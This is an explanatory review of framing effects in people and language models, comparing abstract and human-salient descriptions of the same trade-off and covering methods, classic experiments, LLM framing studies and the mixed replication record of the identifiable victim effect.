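# Framing effects in language model decisions: abstract and human-salient descriptions of the same trade-off

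## Forced choices, framing and option order

A framing effect occurs when describing the same facts differently changes the choice a person or model makes. Psychologists have studied these effects in people since the early 1980s, mostly with short written problems that offer a choice between two programmes or bets. Researchers now give similar problems to large language models. They can test, for example, whether a model chooses differently when a prompt presents the same deaths as a mortality figure or as residents of a town who die.

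Take an invented case. A water company serves one town and has to decide whether to switch to a cheaper treatment process. In abstract units, the options might read:

> Option A cuts annual operating cost by $3 million and raises annual mortality in the service area by 2. Option B leaves both figures unchanged.

With people in view, they might read:

> Under Option A the company saves $3 million a year, and each year two more residents of the town die. Under Option B the company saves nothing, and no more residents die than before.

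Both versions give the same amount of money, number of deaths and period. The first is an abstract description, which states the stakes in units, rates or totals without describing people or scenes. The second is a human-salient description, which draws attention to the people affected and could also name them or narrate what happens to them. Salience is how strongly a description draws attention to one feature of an outcome. The second wording makes the deaths more salient while barely changing the salience of the saving. If a model picks Option A more often under the first wording than under the second, and nothing else in the prompt changes, the difference is a framing effect.

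### From a prompt to a choice probability

To measure that gap, a researcher needs answers that a program can count, so the prompt describes the situation, lists the options under labels such as A and B, and tells the model to pick one. The option it picks is the elicited choice. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) used this procedure in 30,000 tests for 30 cognitive biases and 20 models. Each test is a pair of prompts, a control and a treatment, which match except for the part that should produce the bias. The model answers them in separate calls, so its first answer cannot influence its second. In each call, it first reasons freely about the options, then a follow-up prompt tells it to extract only the option it chose. The tests offered seven or eleven graded answers, but the same steps work with two options.

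With two options, the format is usually a forced choice, in which the model must pick one and cannot abstain or express indifference. This makes answers easy to count but hides how strong the preference is. Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020) showed this with human participants in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*. They first asked people to make two medical projects equally attractive by filling in a missing number, such as how many male patients one project must save to be as good as another that saves 100 female patients. Between 88 and 95 percent of participants valued men and women equally. When the same people later had to choose between the two projects, over 80 percent helped the women, so most evidently did not choose at random. A lopsided result in a forced choice can therefore come from a near-tie that some minor consideration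 breaks in the same direction almost every time, rather than from a strong preference. Near-ties are also where a change of wording is most likely to change the answer.

A single answer from a model is weak evidence because the output can vary from one run to the next. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a sampling procedure then draws one. The simplest remedy is to send the same prompt many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and count the answers. If the model picks Option A in 80 of 100 runs, its estimated choice probability for A is 0.8, with a standard error, usually calculated as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, of 0.04. With 20 runs the standard error would be about 0.09, so a difference between 0.8 and 0.7 on 20 runs each means very little. The results also depend on the temperature, a setting that controls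 how much randomness enters the draw. At temperature zero the procedure always takes the most likely token, so a model that gives A a 51% chance produces the same answer as one that gives it a 99% chance.

The other method reads the token probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. Suppose that where the answer begins, the model puts 0.60 on "A", 0.15 on "B" and the remaining 0.25 on other openings, such as "I" or "The". Dropping the other openings and rescaling gives "A" a probability of 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15) = 0.8. This takes one call instead of a hundred, but it requires access to the probabilities, which some providers withhold, and it records the model's answer before the model has written any reasoning. That is a serious drawback for a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The probability of the final label depends on those steps, so a researcher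 has to sample many complete answers to average over them.

A position effect is a change in choice caused by an option's place in a list rather than its content. For example, a model shows a position effect if it picks the cheaper treatment process when that process comes first but rejects it when it comes second. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Brucks and Toubia, which found that the order and labels of options may sway models' answers too much. Careful experiments therefore use counterbalancing, which means showing every option equally often in every position.

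### Log-odds

Choice probabilities are awkward to compare near 0 and 1, where there is little room left to move. Researchers often convert them to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Choice probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |

Probabilities below one half give the same values with a minus sign, so 0.2 becomes −1.39.

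If the human-salient wording in the water case lowers one model's probability of choosing Option A from 0.8 to 0.5 and another's from 0.95 to 0.8, the first shift is twice as large in percentage points (30 against 15) but smaller in log-odds (1.39 against 1.56). This is because the odds fall by a factor of 4 in the first model and 4.75 in the second. Logarithms turn factors into sums, so a researcher can estimate a framing effect and a position effect on the log-odds scale and add them. Percentage points are more useful for working out how many decisions would change.

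If a model gives the same answer in every run, the observed proportion is 0 or 1 and the log-odds have no finite value. A common correction adds half a count to each option. A model that picks A in 100 of 100 runs then gets ln(100.5/0.5) = 5.30, and one that picks A in 20 of 20 gets 3.71. The difference comes entirely from the number of runs, so very large log-odds are somewhat suspect.

### The disease problem

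The best-known framing experiment is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They gave students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia short questionnaires in class. One problem described two programmes to combat an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people in the United States. For 152 respondents, the outcomes were described as lives saved. Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving no one. Another 155 respondents read the same cover story with the outcomes described as lives lost. Under Program C, 400 people would die, while Program D had a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would.

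| Wording | Chose the sure option | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Lives lost | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of 600 people are saved, 400 die, so A and C describe one outcome, and B and D describe one gamble. But the share choosing the sure option fell by 50 percentage points, or 2.21 in log-odds. Each respondent saw only one version, so we can't tell from the data who would have switched, but if the two groups were alike, at least half of them would have answered differently under the other wording. Psychologists call this gain-loss framing. It violates description invariance, which Kühberger (2023) explains in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* as the rule that a preference between options should not depend on which of several equivalent descriptions a person reads.

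Two features of the problem make the choice easier to sway than an ordinary decision. First, it forces a choice between a sure option and a gamble with the same expected number of survivors, 200, and Kühberger points out that respondents had no way to express indifference. Second, the description of the sure option is incomplete. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, a replication study, notes that the gain version gives the outcome for 200 people and omits the other 400, while the loss version gives the outcome for the 400 and omits the 200. Variants that fill in one or both gaps have amplified, removed or reversed the effect.

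Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their model of how people evaluate risky options. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life matters a little less than the one before. A square root can illustrate this curve, though it is not their estimate. Saving 200 people for certain then has a value of √200, about 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 has a value of a third of √600, about 8.2, so the sure option has the higher value. The preference reverses when the outcomes are described as losses, because the same curve then applies with a minus sign. The value of 400 certain deaths is −20, and that of a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is about −16.3, so the gamble has the higher value. The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which this example leaves out.

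Toubia and colleagues found the same result in a far larger sample when they included the disease problem in a survey of 2,058 people in the United States, recruited to be representative by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants rated their preference from 1, strongly favouring the sure programme, to 6, strongly favouring the gamble. The scale has no midpoint, so it too rules out indifference, but it lets people express a slight preference. The mean was 2.85 for those who read about lives saved and 3.84 for those who read about lives lost, a gap of about one step. When the same people answered the same version again a few weeks later, the means were 2.83 and 3.76. They also report an effect in the same direction among "digital twins", which they built by having a language model imitate each participant, though models vary considerably on gain-loss problems.

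The averages fall on opposite sides of 3.5, the middle of the scale, so the group as a whole still reverses its preference more than four decades later. But the shift is less dramatic than 72 against 22 percent might suggest. A group can switch options even if its average member goes only from mildly preferring one to mildly preferring the other, and a two-option format records the switch but not the strength of the preferences.

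### Three kinds of framing, and a contrast that fits none of them

The disease problem is an example of one of three types of framing in the usual classification. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) drew up this classification in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* because studies that used the word "framing" were manipulating different things and getting mixed results.

In risky choice framing, the options differ in risk, and the wording presents their outcomes as gains or as losses. The researcher measures willingness to take the gamble. The disease problem is the standard example.

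Attribute framing describes one characteristic of a single thing in positive or negative terms and asks people to evaluate it. In the standard example, people rate ground beef as less greasy and better tasting when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychology of Framing*, note that this happens even when people take a bite after reading the label. Kühberger considers attribute framing robust on the whole, but he cites recent work in which the effect shrank or disappeared once people had experience consuming the product.

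In goal framing, a message tries to persuade people to do something by stressing either the benefit of doing it or the harm of not doing it. For example, a leaflet might tell patients that a screening test improves the chance of finding a tumour early, or that skipping the test reduces that chance. The meta-analyses that Kühberger reviews found very small and mostly insignificant effects of goal framing.

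Levin and colleagues define all three types by valence, meaning whether the wording is positive or negative. The two versions of the water company's decision have the same valence, since both count deaths and neither turns deaths into lives saved. The decision also fits none of the three types, because neither option is a gamble, the reader chooses between two plans instead of rating one object, and the text does not urge any particular act. Prospect theory in the simple form above also predicts no difference, since it gives two deaths the same value, −√2 or about −1.4, under both wordings. If the human-salient version changes a model's choice, neither valence nor this form of prospect theory explains it.

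A closer parallel is what communication researchers call emphasis framing. Kühberger takes the distinction from the political scientist James Druckman, whose example is government assistance to the poor, which a speaker can present as a humanitarian act or as a problem of public spending. Flusberg and colleagues quote the political communication scholar Robert Entman, who defines framing as "selection and salience", meaning that the communicator picks out some aspects of a situation and makes them more prominent. They also list concreteness among the differences in language that framing research examines, and this is much closer to the contrast between a mortality figure and residents who die.

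But emphasis frames need not be equivalent. The humanitarian and budgetary presentations give the reader different considerations to weigh, so someone can answer them differently without violating description invariance. The comparison of abstract and human-salient wording combines the focus on salience in emphasis framing with the requirement of identical facts in the disease problem. It is hard to satisfy both, because the easiest way to make people more vivid in a text is to say more about them. If the second version of the water case had mentioned that the two residents were children, a model that then rejected Option A might have been responding to their age rather than to the framing.

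## When two descriptions state the same trade-off

Describing the two residents as children would plainly change the facts of the water case. Most rewrites are harder to judge, because a researcher can mean several things by "the same facts".

One standard is logical equivalence, which means that if either description is true, the other must be too. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a treatment described as having either an 85% survival rate or a 15% mortality rate.

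Information equivalence is stricter than logical equivalence. *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) defines two descriptions as information equivalent when a reader can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them.

Under the loosest standard, two descriptions state the same trade-off if they give the same amounts of whatever the decision is about, even if one draws more attention to some of those amounts and adds minor facts.

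The two wordings of the water case meet only the loosest standard, equal stakes. A visitor who drinks the water and dies in the town adds to mortality in the service area without being a resident. "Raises annual mortality by 2" could also be an average over many years, while "each year two more residents of the town die" means two more deaths every year. These differences are probably too small to change many choices, but they are hard to avoid, because a total can leave open who dies and when, while a sentence about people usually has to specify some of this. Most rewrites from abstract to human-salient wording therefore achieve only equal stakes.

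### One expected death, and Maya

The gap can be much wider. Here is an invented pair:

> Option A causes one expected death.

> Under Option A, Maya, aged seven, will die.

Both descriptions count one death, but the sentence about Maya adds at least three facts. The first is that her death is certain. An expected number of deaths is an average over possible outcomes, so 1,000 people who each face a 1 in 1,000 risk add up to one expected death. If their risks are independent, there is a 37% chance that nobody dies, a 37% chance that exactly one person dies and a 26% chance that two or more die.

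Her age also gives a decision-maker who counts years of life a good reason to treat her death as worse than an average one. If she would otherwise have lived to 80, she loses 73 years, while someone who dies at 70 instead of 80 loses ten. People also know who Maya is, so they might think they owe her a warning or an explanation, which they can't give to an unknown member of a group of 1,000.

A researcher can fix this by moving the missing facts into the abstract version:

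> Option A. Deaths: 1. Probability: 1.00. Person affected: Maya, age 7.

> Maya is seven years old. Under Option A, she will die.

Or the researcher can keep the original risk and take the extra facts out of the human-salient version:

> Option A exposes 1,000 seven-year-olds to independent mortality risks of 0.001 each (expected deaths: 1).

> Under Option A, a thousand seven-year-olds each have an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of dying. On average, one of them will die.

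The two descriptions in each pair now differ in little except emphasis. This weakens the contrast between them, because a record that includes a child's name is barely abstract, and a thousand unnamed children are less vivid than Maya.

The matched record also lets a researcher split an effect into parts. Suppose a model gives these answers (the numbers are invented):

| Wording | Chooses Option A | Log-odds |
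|---|---|---|
| "One expected death" | 80% | 1.39 |
| Record with Maya's name, age and certain death | 35% | −0.62 |
| Sentences about Maya | 25% | −1.10 |

The total drop is 2.49, of which 2.01 comes with the added facts and 0.48 with the change from a record to sentences. A researcher who compared only "one expected death" with the sentences about Maya would attribute the whole drop to framing.

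### What a choice of wording reveals

Matching the facts still doesn't guarantee information equivalence, because readers can draw inferences from the writer's choice of words. McKenzie and colleagues use the example of a 4-ounce measuring cup with water up to the 2-ounce line. "Half full" and "half empty" are both true, but speakers are more likely to say "half empty" if the cup was full before. Hearing "half empty" therefore gives a listener evidence that the cup was once full, which the phrase doesn't state. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage.

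A speaker's choice of description can reveal their opinion in the same way. In an earlier experiment that McKenzie and colleagues describe, people playing supervisors gave a research team more money when told that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when told that 20 of the 50 had failed. Sher and McKenzie then reversed the task by telling participants about a very strong or very weak team and asking them to describe its record to a manager. Participants were more likely to mention successes when the team was strong.

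A simple calculation shows why a rational supervisor might respond to this. Suppose that speakers mention successes for 80% of strong teams and 40% of weak ones, and that the supervisor initially thinks the team is equally likely to be strong or weak. After hearing about successes, the supervisor should think the team is strong with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds. The choice of wording alone raises the log-odds by 0.69.

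Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same explanation for ground beef, in which a listener who hears "75% lean" infers that beef is typically less lean than that. Leong (2017) contrasts this explanation with accounts in which the word "lean" brings favourable thoughts to mind first. On those accounts the framing effect is a bias, because the order of someone's thoughts has nothing to do with the quality of the beef.

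Leakage is a serious possibility in the water case. Someone who writes that two more residents of the town die probably minds those deaths more than someone who writes that mortality rises by 2, so the human-salient wording suggests that the writer opposes Option A. A language model trained on human writing may have learned this connection, and a shift away from Option A may therefore be a response to the writer's apparent opinion. When an experiment assigns the wordings at random, they are not evidence of the writer's opinion, but the model has no way to detect this.

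McKenzie and colleagues add that a speaker's reason for choosing a wording must also justify the listener's choice, a condition that many leakage explanations would fail. They doubt that anyone has shown this for the disease problem. Each wording of that problem describes both programmes in terms of lives saved or both in terms of lives lost, so it is unclear why either would give listeners a reason to choose the sure option over the gamble. The water case meets the condition more easily because only Option A adds deaths, so a wording that stresses deaths counts against Option A alone. Leakage is therefore a more plausible explanation for the effects of human-salient wording than for the disease problem, the best-known framing effect.

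As Sher and McKenzie point out in their reference entry *Framing Effects*, researchers can usually establish logical equivalence by inspecting the descriptions, but to establish information equivalence they have to study how people actually choose their words.

### "At least 200 people will be saved"

Some critics think the two versions of the disease problem aren't even logically equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel argued that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die". On that reading, the sure programme might save more than 200 people in the version about lives saved and fewer than 200 in the version about lives lost, so people could sensibly prefer it only in the first version.

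Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% of his participants chose the sure option when they read about lives saved and 26% when they read about lives lost. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16. But he had only about 38 people in each group, and the reduction was not statistically significant. In *Exactly*, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the test with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" included. They also report results from a colleague who uses "exactly" in a yearly class exercise. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose the sure option when they read about lives saved and 25% when they read about lives lost.

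So the "at least" reading probably doesn't explain most of the effect. McKenzie and colleagues also doubt this explanation, because similar effects appear with gambles for money, where hardly anyone would read a stated sum as a minimum.

The completeness of the descriptions matters more. DeKay (2024) paired each of nine descriptions of the options as gains with each of nine descriptions of them as losses. In most of the 81 pairs, the two descriptions gave different information, and the choice of pair changed the size and even the direction of the framing effect. Yet the effect remained significant in many of the nine pairs with matching information. Mismatched information can distort a framing effect without being its only cause, which is a good reason to match the information before measuring the effect.

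### Two prompts about a deadly vote

Wang and Zhang (2026) report one of the largest framing shifts for language models in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*. They gave 82 models two prompts about a vote between options A and B. In the first, called the survival wording here, every living human must choose. Anyone who picks A survives, and anyone who picks B dies if fewer than half pick B. In the second, the majority wording, the people who picked B die if more than half pick A, and everyone survives if more than half pick B.

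Each model answered each prompt 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers under the survival wording and 68.8% under the majority wording. That is a shift of 3.9 in log-odds, compared with 2.2 for the students who answered the original disease problem. Wang and Zhang call the prompts logically equivalent and conclude that surface cues in the language can override logic.

The prompts differ more than that. The table below lists what happens to a voter in each case and whether the prompt states the outcome or the reader has to infer it.

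| Your vote and the result | Survival wording | Majority wording |
|---|---|---|
| A, and most pick A | You survive (explicit) | You survive (implied) |
| A, and most pick B | You survive (explicit) | You survive (explicit) |
| B, and most pick A | You die (explicit) | You die (explicit) |
| B, and most pick B | You survive (implied) | You survive (explicit) |
| A, and the vote is tied | You survive (explicit) | Not covered |
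| B, and the vote is tied | You survive (implied) | Not covered |

The two descriptions are not strictly logically equivalent because the rule for a tie is missing. But a tie hardly matters with billions of voters, and the more important difference is which outcomes are explicit and which are implied. The survival wording makes it explicit that anyone who picks A is safe, but not that everyone could live if B wins. The majority wording makes that second outcome explicit and links it to B, but the reader has to combine two rules to see that A is always safe.

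Information equivalence also fails because the wording of a prompt is evidence about how other people will vote, if they face the same prompt. A careful voter needs to predict those votes, since a vote for B is safe only if enough others vote for B. If the models had been the whole electorate, B voters would have died under the survival wording and everyone would have lived under the majority wording. A voter who cares only about surviving should still pick A under both wordings, but a voter who also wants to protect those who pick B has a good reason to join them only when B is likely to win.

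The study shows that models answer very differently when two prompts have nearly the same payoffs, but it can't show how much of the 64.5-point gap comes from emphasis, how much from outcomes that models failed to work out, and how much from predictions about other voters. A cleaner test would spell out every outcome in both prompts, including a tie, and change only whether the sentences begin with the individual or the group.

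In an exploratory analysis, Wang and Zhang also compared answers with and without visible reasoning. Between the two wordings, the share of B answers rose from 0.3% to 25.4% with reasoning and from 5.4% to 81.1% without it. The rise without reasoning is three times as large in percentage points, but the shifts in log-odds are similar, at 4.7 with reasoning and 4.3 without. The 0.3% is a single answer out of 362, so the 4.7 is very uncertain.

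The results for individual model families are even less reliable, because the paper mixes two rounds of data. In a table based on five trials per prompt, DeepSeek's models shift by 50 points and Grok's by only 18, which is not significant. In tests on the full data, Grok's shift is significant and DeepSeek's is not.

### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, avoided much of this trouble by using negation, whose effect on meaning is known in advance. They argue that different answers to two paraphrases don't prove that a model has failed if the paraphrases might reasonably mean different things. But a model that agrees with "He should rob the store" has to disagree with "He should not rob the store" to be consistent.

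The study tested 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas, two from each of seven domains such as medicine, finance and the military. In the robbery dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model reads the dilemma and a proposal, then must agree or disagree. Each dilemma had four proposals, and each model responded to each proposal 30 times, for a planned total of 26,880 responses. Disagreeing with a "should not" proposal counts as endorsing the action, so a consistent model should endorse the action at about the same rate whether the proposal says "should" or "should not".

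| Proposal | Chinese commercial models | US commercial models | Small open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should do it | 37% | 25% | 24% |
| They should not do it | 21% | 34% | 77% |
| They should pursue the goal even if it means doing it | 39% | 32% | 31% |
| They should not pursue the goal if it means doing it | 44% | 57% | 100% |

The small models agreed with 24% of the "should" proposals and 23% of the "should not" proposals, so they mostly disagreed with whatever they read, as though the word "not" were missing. This seems to explain the jump from 24% to 77% better than a change in their moral views does. The commercial models were more consistent as groups, but not on every dilemma. In the robbery case, the US models' endorsement rate rose from 40% to 98% when "not" was added to the proposal.

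Elkins and Chun acknowledge that even this contrast is not quite exact, because someone who thinks the robbery is permissible but not required can disagree with both proposals without contradiction. To check how much this mattered, they had two people label a sample of 198 responses, and only one response clearly took that position. The scoring was a larger problem. Of the 102 responses it counted as endorsements, 39 were not, and in 25 of those the model opposed the action. The models' answers still varied with the wording, but less than the agree-or-disagree format suggested. By the human labels, endorsement across all the models was 34% for "should", 26% for "should not" and 42% for the longer negated proposal.

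The longer proposals change the emphasis as well as the negation. In the robbery case, they add the daughter to the sentence the model has to judge ("save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store"). Elkins and Chun therefore don't attribute the 100% to negation alone.

The gap between each model's highest and lowest endorsement rates across the four proposals ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.1 to 0.86 for two of the small models, and all 16 gaps exceeded what random variation would produce. Grok 4.1 had a gap of 0.20 with reasoning and 0.47 without it. Setting the temperature to zero on seven of the models did not reduce the gaps, so random sampling doesn't explain them.

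### Checking a pair before using it

A rewrite from abstract to human-salient wording has no rule as exact as the one for negation, so researchers have to check each pair.

The easiest check is to list the facts in each version, covering who is affected, how many, how likely each outcome is, when it happens and what it costs. It helps to mark each fact as explicit, implied or missing, as in the table for the vote. If a fact is explicit in only one version, the researcher can add it to the other or remove it from both. The original sentence about Maya would fail this check on age, certainty and identity. Adding "exactly" to the numbers in both versions rules out the "at least" reading.

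A list won't catch what a wording only suggests, and the person who wrote both versions is unlikely to notice it. It can help to have people who don't know the hypothesis read one version each and all answer the same questions about the outcomes. The researcher should also ask them which option the writer seems to favour. If readers of the human-salient version more often say that the writer opposes Option A, the wording implies a recommendation, even if every number matches. One remedy is to state in both prompts that a program picked the wording at random, although a model might not take that into account.

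The last check is whether the model can recover the numbers. In a fresh conversation, the researcher shows it one version and asks it to state the quantities for each option. If it gets $3 million and two deaths from both versions of the water case, a simple misreading probably doesn't explain a change in its choice. For the vote, the researcher could ask what happens to people who pick B if 60% of voters do. They survive under either wording. If a model gets this right only with the majority wording, it has missed a fact in the other prompt, and its change of vote is not good evidence of a framing effect.

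## What makes a description vivid or human-salient

Two descriptions that pass all these checks usually still differ in several ways. To find out which differences affected a model's choice, a researcher has to vary them separately.

Suppose a hospital can save money by buying less of a drug. Under Option A, it draws lots among the patients who need the drug, and the two who lose die. Each row below changes one feature of that outcome.

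| Component | Less salient | More salient |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | Patient mortality will rise by 2. | Two more patients will die. |
| Identification | The hospital will draw two patients by lot, and they will die. | The hospital has drawn two patients by lot, and they will die. |
| Singularity | Two patients will die. | One patient will die, and so will one other. |
| Narrative detail | Two patients will die without the drug. | The drug will run out, two patients will go without it, and they will die. |
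| Emotional language | Two patients will die. | Heartbreakingly, two patients will die. |
| Closeness to the reader | Two of the hospital's patients will die. | Two of your patients will die. |

The last row assumes that the reader already knows from both prompts that they run the hospital. Otherwise "your" adds a fact. "Heartbreakingly" adds nothing about the patients, but it reveals the writer's opinion, so that pair isn't information equivalent. Identification in this narrow sense means only that someone has settled who the victims are. Giving a name or a photograph adds information, since a name often suggests a person's sex and background.

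The predictions researchers test on models come mostly from studies of charitable giving. In 1987 a child known as Baby Jessica fell into a well in Texas, and the public sent over $700,000. Appeals to prevent accidents among children not yet identified rarely raise that much. People give more help to a specific, described person than to a statistical group in equal or greater need, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect.

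### A victim already chosen

Baby Jessica differed from a statistical victim in many ways, including how much people knew about her. Small and Loewenstein (2003) isolated the effect of identification in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* by varying only whether the victim had already been chosen.

In a laboratory experiment, students at Carnegie Mellon University started with $10 in tokens, and half of them lost the tokens in a draw. Each student who kept the money could share it with one of the losers, identified only by a number. The 39 who drew the recipient's number before deciding how much to give gave $3.42 on average, while the 37 who drew it afterwards gave $2.12. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the researchers assigned whole sessions to one version of the experiment or the other, so the students' decisions may not have been fully independent.

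They then approached people at an airport, shopping centres and other public places around Pittsburgh. After a paid survey, 234 people received $5 and a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. The letter described four families and said either that the charity had already chosen which one would get the next house or that it would choose later. People gave $2.93 on average in the first case and $2.33 in the second (p = 0.05), and 31% and 43% gave nothing, respectively.

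A reader might infer from "will decide" that the charity is less organised or the family less needy. When Small and Loewenstein asked 42 other students about this, their ratings of the charity's organisation and the family's need were nearly identical under the two wordings. That is some evidence against information leakage, though a comparison with about 21 students per wording could easily have missed a small difference. These experiments come closer than most work on identifiable victims to changing salience without changing the stakes.

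### One child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, added personal details step by step and crossed them with the number of victims. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University about one sick child, or eight, who would die unless someone raised 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000 then) for a drug. The students said how much they would give, but no money changed hands. The mean amounts were:

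| What the appeal gave | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and picture | 84 | 43 |

The details made no significant difference for the eight children. For the single child, only the version with a picture raised significantly more than the version with no details. The dip at "age" was not significant, and the amounts varied so much that the standard deviation for "age and name" was 123, well above the mean for that version. The table is therefore poor evidence for any precise ordering of the details.

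A second study, of 112 students, used only the two extremes. The mean for a single child was 53 with full details and 36 without. For the group, it was 30 with details and 45 without. In a third study, 78 students could give real money, including the ten shekels they had just earned. Those who saw one identified child gave 6.4 shekels on average, and those who saw eight gave 3.2.

Kogut and Ritov conclude that identification works mainly for single victims. Their students saw an appeal for either one child or eight, and the drug cost the same in both, so the same money would save eight children instead of one. Because the outcomes differ, this is not a framing contrast. A framing experiment on single victims has to keep the total number of lives fixed, as the hospital table does, and this is a much weaker change than the one the students saw.

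### Statistics next to a story

Adding accurate, relevant statistics to a vivid description can weaken its effect. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested this in *Sympathy and callousness* with 159 people on a university campus in Pennsylvania, who had each earned $5 for a short survey and could give any of it to Save the Children. One letter described Rokia, a poor seven-year-old girl in Mali, and included her picture. Another gave statistics on the millions of people facing hunger in Africa, and a third contained both. The average gift was $2.38 for Rokia alone and $1.14 for the statistics alone. Combining them brought in $1.43, which was 40% less than Rokia's description raised by itself.

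The gap between the first two letters is much harder to interpret because they differed in country, victims and the apparent usefulness of a gift, as well as in vividness. Rokia's letter said that a gift would change her life for the better and help provide food, education and medical care. The statistical letter listed food shortages in Malawi, a failed maize harvest in Zambia, displaced people in Angola and hunger in Ethiopia, but did not describe what a gift would do for anyone. The letters therefore do not meet the standards for matched descriptions, because they do not describe the same stakes.

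Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026), in *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, found a partly similar pattern with videos of about five and a half minutes on the humanitarian crisis in Somalia. Their 460 participants could donate up to $2 of real earnings. The average donation was $1.02 after stories and photographs of individuals, $0.86 after charts and statistics, and $0.75 after a mixture of the two. Only the difference between the stories and the mixture was statistically significant. The mixed video contained half of each kind of material, so people could have donated less because it added statistics or because it left out some of the stories.

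Almost all of these donors saw a single appeal and decided how much to give, whereas a model in a forced choice sees both options together. A related paper, *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005), also varied whether people considered one target or could give to both. As Small and colleagues describe the result, people gave more to a single identified victim than to a group when they saw only one of the two, but gave similar amounts when they saw both. So even if vivid wording raises donations, it might have less effect when the alternative is shown alongside it.

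### How far the effect has held up

The early experiments on the identified victim effect were small, and larger ones have mostly failed to find it. In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identification and helping. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, note that the effects in the three studies with the greatest statistical power were all close to zero. One of these studies had 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004.

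A correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation, which converts to roughly 0.18 in log-odds. That is enough to move a choice probability from 50% to 54.5%. The shift in the original disease problem was about twelve times as large in log-odds. A researcher would need about 1,900 runs of each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.18 in a language model on one item.

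Even that figure is probably too high, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish than studies that don't. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) reanalysed the same collection with a correction for this, and the correlation fell to 0.002. They also repeated the comparison in *Sympathy and callousness* between an identified child and statistics, and found no effect. FORRT lists that attempt as a failed replication in its atlas. The effect explained 0.0% of the variation in responses, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was 0.3%.

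Majumder and colleagues replicated Kogut and Ritov's second study. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, then recruited 2,003 people in the United States through an online labour market. After exclusions, 1,835 remained, of whom 930 were in the four conditions that matched the original. Participants imagined they had earned $5 and stated how much they would give.

| Appeal | One child | Eight children |
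|---|---|---|
| No identifying details | $2.85 | $2.70 |
| Age, name and picture | $2.75 | $2.72 |

Identifying a single child raised contributions by 0.62 standard deviations in the original study but lowered them by 0.05 in the replication (95% confidence interval −0.23 to 0.13). That interval allows for a very small increase, but not one close to the original estimate.

This result may not be final, because the donations were hypothetical and participants could offer at most $5, whereas the original question had no limit. About 36% of participants in one condition offered the full $5, so the cap may have hidden part of an effect. The children's photographs were also slightly distorted to protect their identity. But Majumder and colleagues list other failures to find the effect, using different methods, including three studies totaling 1,508 participants that found no overall effect of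 identification. They also list work in which three adults attracted more help than one. However, a study of real donation appeals found that adding a photograph increased giving, and *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies on group size, describes demonstrations of greater aid to one person than to many as common in the literature.

The general claim that people give more to identified victims has not held up. The effect may still exist for particular kinds of appeal, but we can't assume that a name or a picture will reliably change what people do. An experiment that finds no such effect in a language model may therefore match the best human studies, while a large effect would mean the model differs from the people in them.

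Closeness had more effect on offers in the same experiment. Majumder and colleagues told some participants that the identified children were American and others that they were Russian. Across the single child and the group, offers averaged about $2.87 for American children and $2.40 for Russian children. With no nationality stated, the average for identified children was about $2.74, so most of the gap came from lower offers to the Russian children. However, nationality is a fact about the recipients, so this result doesn't show that describing the same person as closer would have the same effect.

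None of these experiments varied emotional language alone. There is some evidence that concreteness has an effect, but it concerns a different judgement, people's estimates of their own risk. Kogut and Ritov cite work in which people thought they were more likely to have a car accident if they had read vivid, concrete newspaper reports of one than if they had read a less vivid version of the same information.

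### Emotion, share of the group, or attention

The usual explanation for the identifiable victim effect is that a specific person arouses more sympathy or distress, and people who feel more give more. In Kogut and Ritov's second study, distress averaged 5.3 out of 7 for the identified single child and 4.0 for the unidentified one, and students who reported more distress offered more money. Small and colleagues found that people gave Rokia $2.34 after a task about their feelings and significantly less after a set of arithmetic problems. Neither task changed how much people gave in response to statistics.

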